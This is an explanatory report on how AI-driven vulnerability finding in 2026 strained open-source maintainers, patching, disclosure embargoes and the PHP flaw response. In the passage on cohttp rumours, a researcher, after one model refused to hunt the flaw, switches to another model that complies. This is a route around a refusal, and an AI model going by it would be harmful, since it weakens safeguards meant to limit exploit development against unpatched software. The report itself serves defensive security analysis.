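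The maintainers test the fix before releasing it. Computers can run a library's tests quickly, and AI can write more of them. But nobody can test every program that uses the library, so some problems appear only after the release. The maintainers may also have to apply the fix to older versions that people still use.

Maintainers do not control the distribution of their fixes. AI can help a phone maker test the new version, but the fix may still have to wait for the next scheduled update.

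A phone's owner may be able to install a fix with one tap, but a company has to find every copy of the affected library, including copies inside products it bought from others, and choose a time when it can tolerate restarting the systems that use it.

The early stages can go quickly when maintainers have time and good reports. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged fixes for eight issues within hours. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) mentions three flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that OpenAI found and Google fixed within days after they entered the code.

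### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Suppose the image library receives 20 reports a week. Its maintainers can spare 24 hours a week between them, and each report takes three hours: one to check it, one to write a fix, and one to test and release it. They can finish eight reports a week, so the backlog grows by 12 a week. After ten weeks, 120 reports are waiting. If the maintainers take them in order, the next report to arrive will wait 105 days, longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline.

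Even if a model wrote every fix instantly and perfectly, each report would still take two hours, so the maintainers would finish 12 a week and the backlog would grow by eight. It would shrink only if reports arrived more slowly than the maintainers finished them.

Anthropic's dashboard shows a real backlog of this kind. The table compares its counts for open-source projects on two dates.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average change per week |
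|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Findings with a known patch | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Findings with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% | |

At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent nothing new. The weekly figures are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals.

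Not all of the 4,458 are waiting for a repair. Some are probably false alarms, since most of the reports went out without an outside check. Maintainers have decided not to fix others, and they may have fixed some without Anthropic noticing. If reports went out at a steady rate, about 1,900 of them were less than 90 days old. But even if every known patch was for an older report, only about a fifth of those had one.

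Most of the delay seems to come after maintainers first respond. Of the 3,635 reports they had replied to, at least 3,006 had no known patch, while another 1,452 reports had no reply. A reply doesn't mean that maintainers have finished triage.

Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. An article on longform.social about Anthropic's May update reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs disclosed to them, or 14%. If those 530 are part of the 1,596 in the table, they had patched only about 2% of the rest. Anthropic said the numbers were low partly because the 90-day window had not yet closed and it was probably missing some patches.

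The gap between finding and fixing is larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet reported. Anthropic held these back partly because its capacity is limited and partly because it paces its reports. It explains in its glossary that it contacts maintainers according to how severe the findings are and how many reports they already have. Sending everything at once would move the backlog to the maintainers without getting more flaws fixed.

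### What maintainers say, and what help they get

In the April exchange that Dahlman joined, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search for flaws. Some maintainers on those projects were already using AI to write fixes and advisories. Dahlman expected models to speed up reporting more than repair, and warned that urgent requests slow maintainers further by making them switch between tasks. Paid product security teams at software vendors tell VulnCheck that they are overwhelmed too.

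European law has added to the work. Since September 11, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required organizations that look after open-source projects to report flaws that attackers are actively using, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The act exempts these organizations from penalties.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. An agreed pace lets them deal with serious flaws first and keeps reports from piling up. But it doesn't give them more working hours, and the flaws Anthropic hasn't yet reported remain in the software.

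Reports that include a proposed patch can save maintainers some of the work of writing a fix. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends such reports (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). The scanner also skips human review, which had become a bottleneck (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

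Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic therefore intends the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, according to its *OSS Scanner*. At curl, only five of the scanner's 45 claimed vulnerabilities were confirmed. Projects that are already behind would probably lose time overall.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, launched in June with Trail of Bits, adds human labor instead. Security engineers ask each project's maintainers what help they want, check every finding before passing it on, and write patches and tests. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

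In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 sets of code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, and maintainers had already closed 19 of those with a fix. These numbers exclude private reports and include new tests, features and other improvements that don't fix a vulnerability, so the 58% merge rate can't be compared directly with the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard.

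The program may be hard to expand. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research staff to the first round. Just over 30 projects had joined by the time it published that round's results, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects.

Money could pay for more of this work, but most of what Anthropic has offered can be spent only on its models. In April it donated $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in August, all in usage credits. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. TNW objects that "credits are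 not maintainers". A project can't do much with more patches if nobody is free to review them.

### Installing the fixes

Large companies have more money than volunteer projects, but they also have more systems to fix. In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to help fix flaws found by Mythos and other AI models, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). About 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff were already doing the same work.

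Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, said he had worried that the bank couldn't get through the findings quickly enough. The contractors were still there in October, though he expected the need for them to fade. Moynihan put the cost at over $200 million, but that also covers work on the bank's money-laundering controls, and he didn't say how much went to each, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). If a tenth of it went to software flaws, the bank spent five times as much on its own systems as Anthropic gave open-source organizations in cash.

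Some software will never get a fix. The vendor may have gone out of business or stopped supporting that version, or the device may have no way to accept an update. The owner can replace the system, disconnect it from the network, or filter out suspicious traffic before it reaches the system. These options can all be expensive or disruptive, so old systems often stay in use with known flaws. Anthropic suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors, but the owner would still have to test and install the new version.

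### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, nine large organizations had outages that made the news. More than 450 million users of Microsoft 365 lost email, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. Many people suspected that companies were breaking their own systems by rushing out security patches.

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) went through the reported causes one by one. The table adds a detail about Microsoft from the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

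| Organization | Reported cause | Link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | In part, a failure during a server upgrade | Not established |
| FAA | A new router in Arkansas may have set off a flood of connection attempts | None reported |
| Workday | Services at a backup site wrote to live databases | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Not established |
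| National Security Agency | A patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites | Confirmed |
| Apple | An internal update | Not established |
| Anthropic, United Airlines, Marriott | None made public | Unknown |

Only the NSA outage has a confirmed link to a security patch. The patch fixed flaws that became known the month before, and it slowed the agency's classified internal network. Microsoft's upgrade and Apple's update may have included security fixes, but companies change their systems for other reasons too. The FAA and Workday failures look like ordinary mistakes in equipment and backup work.

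Hochstein also mentions reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. The executives and the NSA would know about their own systems, but not necessarily about Apple's or the FAA's. According to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch. The research chief of Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports from users, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend in outages. If hurried patching were breaking systems everywhere, outages should be increasing.

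The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were linked. Hurried patching could still have played a part, because organizations under the same pressure could each make separate mistakes. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, pointed to both the "ancient" systems at agencies like the FAA and the new demands that AI creates. The Wall Street Journal report *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) quotes her and describes IT staff going without sleep to keep up with patches.

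Hurried patching therefore caused one of the nine outages and may have contributed to a few others. To determine whether it did, the companies would have to say why they made each change when they did and whether they cut testing short. Whatever caused those outages, installing a patch without waiting to test it can take down the system it was meant to protect, but the flaw stays open to attackers during testing.

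### Does repair capacity matter more than discovery?

Pesoli and colleagues argue that it does. Models have made suspected flaws cheap to produce, so what is scarce now is the work of checking reports, preparing fixes and releasing them. Security then improves only as fast as people can do that work. They express the argument as a sum:

Cost per accepted fix = (generating reports + checking them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ number of genuine vulnerabilities

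Pesoli and colleagues use the example of the Firefox search with Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities. If an expert earning $100 to $250 an hour spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, checking all of them costs $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Anthropic didn't publish what the search cost, so they assume $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. On those assumptions, free searching would cut the combined cost of searching and checking by only a quarter to a half. Fixing the flaws would cost extra.

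Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that all of these figures except the number of reports are assumptions. The example also makes the search look more wasteful than it was, because the other 90 reports described real bugs worth knowing about.

They conclude that whoever searches for flaws should also pay to check them and prepare the patches, and that open-source projects should judge these efforts by "accepted fixes per maintainer-hour". Patch the Planet comes close to this arrangement. OSS Scanner supplies patches but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

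Evidence from open-source projects supports the argument, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of Anthropic's reported findings by November. Organizations that pay people to fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). "Security issues" may be a much looser category than vulnerabilities, but the difference still suggests that a shortage of staff slows repair more than the difficulty of the fixes does.

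Discovery still matters, even to a project with a long backlog. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, finding one critical flaw can be worth more than fixing ten minor ones. Defenders also need to find some flaws before attackers do. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's count of 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025. For about 29% of them, attacks had begun by the day the CVE record was published. Patching published flaws faster would have been too late for those, but finding them earlier might have helped. The other 71% were public before the first known attack, so faster patching could have protected people. This supports the argument for faster patching, but the count leaves out undetected attacks, and skilled attackers with secret flaws work hard to avoid detection.

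The proposed measure also stops too early, when maintainers accept a fix. The fix protects nobody until users install it, and Bank of America needed thousands of people for its share of the installation work. If AI and better funding let maintainers release fixes faster, banks, hospitals and government agencies will have more updates to test and install each week, and the backlog may move to them.

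## Why is it harder to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed?

Reporting a flaw privately protects users only if the flaw stays secret until they can get a fix. Language models have increased three risks to that secrecy: someone else may find the flaw in the meantime, attackers can study the fix once it is public to learn what was wrong, and people can learn where to look from a rumour about the flaw even before a fix exists.

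### The chance of a second finder

The best-known estimate of rediscovery comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organization RAND of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, other people found and made public about 5.7% of the underlying flaws.

A simple formula converts this into a chance for any period. Suppose second finders turn up at random, at a constant average rate of λ per day. The chance that at least one turns up within T days is then

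P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

where exp(−λT) is the chance that nobody does. A chance of 5.7% a year means that λ is about 0.00016, which gives 1.4% over 90 days. The other two rates in the table are only illustrations.

| Assumed rate | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 5.7% a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Twenty times RAND's rate | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| A second finder every two days on average | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

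At RAND's rediscovery rate, a 90-day deadline is fairly safe. At twenty times that rate, someone else finds one flaw in four within the 90 days, and cutting the deadline to 30 days removes most of that risk. At the highest rate, even a one-week deadline is too long.

Real rates aren't constant, so the formula is only approximate. Ablon and Bogart's median for 90 days was 0.87%, lower than the formula gives. Their data also leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Ablon noted in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that a hostile government, for example, could have been secretly using some of the same flaws.

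Other researchers found much higher rates before AI was a factor. In a 2017 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Herr, Schneier and Morris reported that 15% to 20% of the flaws in their data were found again by someone else within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days, about fifteen times RAND's rate.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rediscovery rate was low because people who build exploits in private look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report flaws publicly. Rediscovery therefore depends on how similar the searchers are, and by 2026 many of them were using the same few models.

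### Same model, same flaws

*PROBE* (2026) tested how much AI agents' findings overlap. In nine runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked for bugs in software, including bugs that people had already found. For each type of bug, the researchers measured how well the runs' findings matched each other, then divided that by how well they matched the human findings. A ratio of 1 would mean the runs matched each other no better than they matched people. The median ratio across 28 types of bugs was 6.3, and the lowest was 2.9.

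Different models also tended to find the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine Luna runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that none of them had. If each model had found bugs at random, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. The study covers bugs in general, so the numbers may differ for vulnerabilities.

AI-found flaws probably don't all have the same chance of being rediscovered. If a flaw turns up every time someone repeats a search, other people have probably already found it, while one that turns up once in hundreds of runs may stay secret much longer. A finder could roughly estimate this risk by running the search again, preferably with a different model.

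Maintainers began to mention frequent duplicate reports in the spring. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of the Linux company Red Hat was seeing duplicates during embargoes. In *Documentation* (2026), Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, mentions up to three reports of one issue within two days.

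The closest thing to a measured rate is an informal estimate from Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a project for sharing files between computers. He said in May that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. If all the second reports came within 90 days, λ would be about 28 times RAND's value, but Bagnall gave no time period.

Counts of duplicate reports can understate or overstate how many people found a flaw independently. They leave out people who find a flaw and never report it, including attackers. They may also include people whose discoveries weren't independent, because researchers share prompts and hear about one another's findings.

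In a more extreme case, the security researcher Himanshu Anand told a company in late April about a flaw that let customers of its online shop get goods without paying. The company replied that Anand was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. Anand worried that if so many honest people had found the flaw, others had probably found it and said nothing.

That case shows how bad the problem can get, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Many people were likely to find the flaw, because it was easy to exploit and in a shop that outsiders could test. Researchers also have more reason to write about a flaw that ten rivals found too than about one that nobody else found.

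### From a patch to an exploit

A patch usually shows an attacker where the mistake was, but turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to take skilled people weeks. The exploit developers in Ablon and Bogart's data needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a fully working exploit. They finished 71% of the exploits within 31 days, and one in ten took more than 90. An attacker starting from a patch would also have to identify the flaw first.

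Anand tried the same kind of work with an AI model after the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, released several security fixes. It took 30 minutes to get from reading the announcement to a working exploit, with the work mostly done by the model. The exploit could only knock a test application offline on Anand's own machine, and React's developers had published an explanation of the fixes. RAND's 22 days covered more demanding exploits, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the change. Mythos Preview built 181 exploits in the Firefox experiment, which is better evidence that models can also do the harder work.

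Companies that keep their source code secret don't publish the lines a fix changed. An attacker has to find the changes by comparing the old and new versions of the finished program, then run the program to test any theory about the flaw. *CyberBinGym* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do this and build an exploit. Even critical systems can run for months or years without installing an available patch, so attackers who save a few weeks have more time to exploit the flaw on those systems.

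Most attackers are much slower than Anand was. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited*, reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 a year earlier. That median covers only flaws with confirmed attacks, which are a small minority. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery, 14 had confirmed attacks. So 30 minutes is possible with an easy flaw, but 80 days is closer to the usual time. But administrators can't tell in advance which patch attackers will study on the first day.

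Delays in assigning CVE numbers can make the patch gap worse. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August. Craig-Wood has to release fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". Attackers can read these fixes immediately, but organizations that track flaws by CVE number may not notice them for weeks.

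### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux incidents in the spring showed how a public fix can defeat an embargo. The security firm Theori published the first flaw, Copy Fail, on April 29. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, and it affected major versions of Linux going back to 2017. A Theori researcher had an idea about where the kernel's cryptography code might go wrong, and the firm's AI tool searched that code in about an hour.

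The kernel's security team had received the report months earlier. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026) says the flaw did not obviously stand out from others until the finder published the exploit. By then the team had handled hundreds, if not thousands, of other reports.

At the end of April, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told the kernel's maintainers about two related flaws, called Dirty Frag, that also let a user take control of a machine. Kim sent patches for them to a public mailing list for kernel developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On May 7, Kim gave the details to a private list for Linux distributions, the organizations that package Linux for users. They agreed to keep the details secret until May 12.

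The secrecy lasted less than a day. One of the fixes was already in a public copy of the kernel's code, and another researcher had said publicly that it appeared to repair the same kind of flaw as Copy Fail. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) describes reading the fix, recognizing what it repaired, and publishing a working exploit on May 7. Kim then published everything with the distributions' agreement, although one of the two flaws had no finished fix. Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day.

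SiCk said the work started from the public fix, without knowledge of the embargo or contact with anyone on the private list. This account supports neither some people's belief that a list member had leaked the flaw nor the explanation in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved in finding the flaw.

Dirty Frag is therefore weak evidence about what models can do, but stronger evidence of a problem in the disclosure process, because the distributions had agreed to keep a secret that the fix had already revealed. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026), who works on the Gentoo distribution, thought the episode revealed a lot about how quickly people now go from fixes to exploits. If one skilled person can turn a fix into an exploit without AI, many more people can do it with models.

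The Linux kernel's rules make this kind of gap likely. *Security bugs*, a page in the kernel's documentation, advises people not to contact the distributions' private list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Kernel developers usually discuss and accept fixes in public, so an attacker who watches that work may learn about a flaw before the distributions do.

### A rumour as a lead

The library cohttp, used to build web servers in the programming language OCaml, had a flaw that let visitors read files outside the folder a website was supposed to share. According to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), someone reported the flaw privately on August 11, 2026. The maintainers opened a public pull request, a proposed change that others can review, on August 14 and released the fixed version on August 20.

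Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, said his website was receiving attempts to exploit this type of flaw within about ten minutes. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the ten minutes started when the pull request was opened, so the attempts began six days before users could install the release. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes.

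The timing doesn't prove it, because attackers constantly scan websites for this common type of flaw and some of the attempts could have been a coincidence. The attempts also don't show that anyone had a working exploit, or that a model wrote the requests.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more worrying for disclosure. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the patch was public. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

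A rumour helps a searcher because most of the money spent on a search goes on checking code where there is nothing to find. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost about $20,000 for a thousand runs, or about $20 each. If a rumour narrowed a similar search from a thousand files to ten, one run on each would cost about $200. The searcher would also know there was a flaw to find, and so have more reason to keep trying after a few failures.

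A hint also makes weaker models more useful. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes tests run soon after Mythos Preview was announced, in which small and open-weight models often recognized the same flaws when researchers gave them only the faulty function. In a separate test, models running on one consumer graphics card found the flaw but raised so many false alarms that it was hard to pick out, until the researchers added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code. A rumour rarely identifies the faulty function, so these tests show the most that a hint could help.

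CERT/CC's old advice against hinting at undisclosed flaws is now more persuasive, at least for small projects. For a library like cohttp, the product's name and the words "file access" might be enough for an AI model to find the flaw.

Rumours are also hard to prevent when many people have to work on a fix. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several open-source projects, said that handling so many reports privately was causing people to break embargoes by accident more often. A full leak, like the one involving PHP later in the year, gives attackers much more information than a rumour does.

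### Should maintainers give up on embargoes?

Stanley started a long argument on oss-security on April 28. He was tempted to assume that if a researcher had found a flaw with a language model, anyone else could easily find it too, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a model for help with a secret flaw might be adding it to the training data.

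Dahlman thought the training risk was small because the lists that handle these flaws allow embargoes of at most 14 days, and training a new model takes far longer. Stanley later passed on a colleague's estimate that new data takes about six months to reach public models.

Willy Tarreau had already gone further than Stanley. He was merging and releasing fixes without waiting, after removing unnecessary details from each change's public description. He wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He thought attackers didn't need the strongest model, since a determined person could run a small one several times. Renaud Allard replied that embargoes had always been a poor idea.

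Dahlman objected that it matters how someone found the flaw. A small model on a home computer might find one flaw, while finding another might take Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The *PROBE* results support this distinction, since models mostly agreed on the bugs that were easy for them. Dahlman also argued that dropping an embargo interrupts maintainers more without reducing their work or getting fixes out. ROI AI, a company that posted in the thread, added that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

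Stanley disagreed about the workload, arguing that a public report lets the whole community help with a fix, while a private one depends on a few overworked coordinators. Public reporting probably works better for large projects like his than for a library with two volunteers, where it might attract more attackers than helpers. Even Stanley didn't abolish embargoes, but decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid them unless necessary.

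The Linux kernel project changed its rules. On May 6, Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau called this "only 99.9% true", because someone might have found a flaw through unusual skill or luck, but he admitted that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

By May 17 the new rule was in the kernel's documentation. It tells people who used AI to find a bug to treat the bug as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. It also tells them to keep the code that triggers the bug private and give it to maintainers only on request. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux…* gives one practical reason for the change. Nobody outside the private list could see what others had already reported, so maintainers spent their time telling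 people about fixes they had merged weeks before. In two years, reports to the list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle noted that the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley too.

Fixing flaws quickly and quietly, as Tarreau does, creates a different problem, because distributions miss security fixes that nobody points out, according to Yves-Alexis Perez of the distribution Debian. An attacker can have a model read every change to one program, while a distribution has to track thousands of programs. Kroah-Hartman expects some help from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will also require open-source projects to report their security fixes, but not until December 2027.

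Much of the disagreement comes from using "embargo" for two different delays. The first is the time before a fix exists. The chance that someone else will find the same flaw makes it more dangerous to delay work on a fix. The second is the time between finishing a fix and releasing it, which lets distributions prepare so that all their users can get it at once. Faster exploits make that preparation more valuable, as Bagnall argued, because anyone who gets the fix late is exposed as soon as it becomes public.

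The Linux kernel's documentation lets maintainers hold back a finished fix for a secret flaw for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare to distribute it. Fixes for public flaws go out immediately. Kernel developers now treat flaws found with AI as public, so distributions get no time to prepare for those fixes, even when nobody else has found the flaws.

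Bagnall doubted that every project needs the same process. Some engineers he works with spend all their time planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running data centers, while their own computers update curl automatically. An early warning helps people who have to plan an upgrade much more than it helps someone whose computer will install the fix that night.

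## How were the largest finds of late 2026 handled?

Embargoes are most useful when many organizations need time to prepare for the same fix. In late 2026, AI models helped find flaws in PHP and Java, programming languages used across much of the internet, and weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. Huge numbers of organizations depended on each. The people who knew about the problems had to decide whom to warn, how much to tell them, and how long to wait before telling everyone else.

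### PHP: a known flaw becomes an emergency

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server that runs PHP. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Constantin (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*, reports that the risk was highest where the web server Apache runs PHP inside itself. There, an attacker's request could trigger the flaw before any of the website's own code ran, so careful programming by the site's owner could not prevent the attack.

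PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, when the first outside security audit in several years reported it. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, on why the flaw stayed in place. Every possible fix risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or requiring changes to so many outside extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

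In the summer of 2026, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to audit PHP's source code, which OpenAI paid for through Patch the Planet. A Calif researcher reported a bug to PHP on August 11. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the bug was two years old, and researchers using AI had turned it into working exploits in two weeks. The PHP Foundation says the reports made the bug's full impact clear and that fixing it was its security team's top priority from August 11.

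AI mattered more for showing what an attacker could do with this flaw than for finding it. In 2024, the developers could reasonably rank the bug below other work because nobody had a way to exploit it. Other projects have probably set bugs aside for the same reason, and those decisions are now less safe.

Calif said it had used generally available models without special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the models did. If so, an attacker with similar expertise could have done the same that summer.

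Several others found the flaws. Calif credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws some weeks after Calif, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own system. OpenAI and Trail of Bits also found them. These searches overlapped, since OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet and Wiz used one of the same models as Calif. But attackers could use that model too, so the overlap is no reason to think they would miss the flaws.

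### How the PHP embargo failed

The PHP flaws stayed secret for 69 days. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes and planned the release, while OpenAI led a group, including Wiz and Cloudflare, that prepared protections in advance. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) calls the process, up to the release, in some ways a model of how security researchers and AI companies can work together.

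Rumours of the flaws appeared on social media on October 19. The developers brought the release forward by one day, to October 21, and said they couldn't go faster because they were still packaging the fix.

Calif then mistakenly published a video that showed its proof of concept working against several targets and revealed more details about the flaws. Calif deleted the video, but copies were already circulating, and the foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. The foundation checked several of those attempts on the evening of October 20 and found none that worked.

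Early the next morning, the software distributor Chainguard released versions of its product with the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The foundation says Chainguard broke the embargo on its own, which let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

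Once rumours start, every distributor in an embargo is tempted to release the fix early, because that protects its own customers right away while the added danger falls mostly on other distributors' customers. The temptation is strongest in the last few days, when the fix is ready and the most organizations have it.

Website owners without a patch could do little except take their sites offline. CERT-EU (the cybersecurity agency for EU institutions) and Britain's NCSC advised organizations to disconnect systems, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. The leaks therefore did damage even though the foundation had found no working exploit among the outside attempts it checked.

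### Who could install the PHP fix?

The official fixes covered PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a service that analyzes malicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version too old to receive official updates. Another 85,000, less than 2%, were running the newest releases available just before the patches came out. VirusTotal counted systems where PHP was visible from the internet and did not confirm that each one was vulnerable.

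Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. VirusTotal's figure of 15% is much lower, but it is a minimum, and systems can also go unpatched because nobody maintains them.

The owners of those systems gained little from the ten weeks of secrecy. They might have used the time to move to a newer version, but because of the embargo, they didn't know they needed to. Once the details were public, they had to upgrade in a hurry, find a distributor that had adapted the fix for older versions, or rely on filters that block suspicious requests.

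Cloudflare reported attempts to exploit the flaws on the first day. Four weeks later, Condon (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, described the flaws as widespread and dramatic but comparatively difficult to exploit, though an attacker could run code "with a bunch of work." Given that description, attackers had probably not taken over PHP sites in large numbers by then. But it isn't a count of victims, and some break-ins take months to come to light.

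### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It said it was already working on several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months." *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages in the proposed process.

| Stage | Who joins | What they do |
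|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, and have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws |
| 2 | Affected organizations that need a head start | Adapt the fix for older versions, test workarounds, write filters that block attacks |
| 3 | Governments | Join the response; for PHP these included the White House, CISA and partners abroad |
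| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare, once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled |
| 5 | Everyone | Install the released patch, with published guidance and continuing help |

Maintainers make the final decision about which organizations hear about a flaw early. They are supposed to consider whether an organization protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organizations should get the same treatment, and each learns only what its job requires. A company watching for attacks might need only the traces that an attack leaves in network logs, while one testing a filter might need a working exploit.

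Adding most organizations late lowers the risk of a leak. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. The real chances are unknown and probably rise when rumours begin. But waiting gives the organizations in stage 4 the least time, and a small hosting company may need more time than a large one.

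The three criteria would probably not have prevented either of the PHP leaks that have a known source. Calif had reported the flaw, so it already knew about it. Chainguard protected other organizations and needed time to prepare, so only doubts about its discretion could have excluded it, and maintainers can't easily judge discretion in advance.

The plan's list of reasons to reconsider the schedule may be more useful. The reasons are an attack, a leak, a public patch that gives the flaw away, and a stalled repair that leaves users at greater risk. If everyone in an embargo agreed beforehand how to respond to a leak, a distributor would have less reason to act alone. The reason about stalled repairs also fits what happened to the PHP flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation has since announced dozens of changes of its own, and it says a serious flaw with a difficult fix would now reach its leadership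 much sooner.

It is less certain that maintainers would be in charge in practice. In the PHP case, OpenAI paid for the audit, provided the model and led the response. A handful of core developers could find it hard to overrule a company doing so much of the work, even if the plan allows them to.

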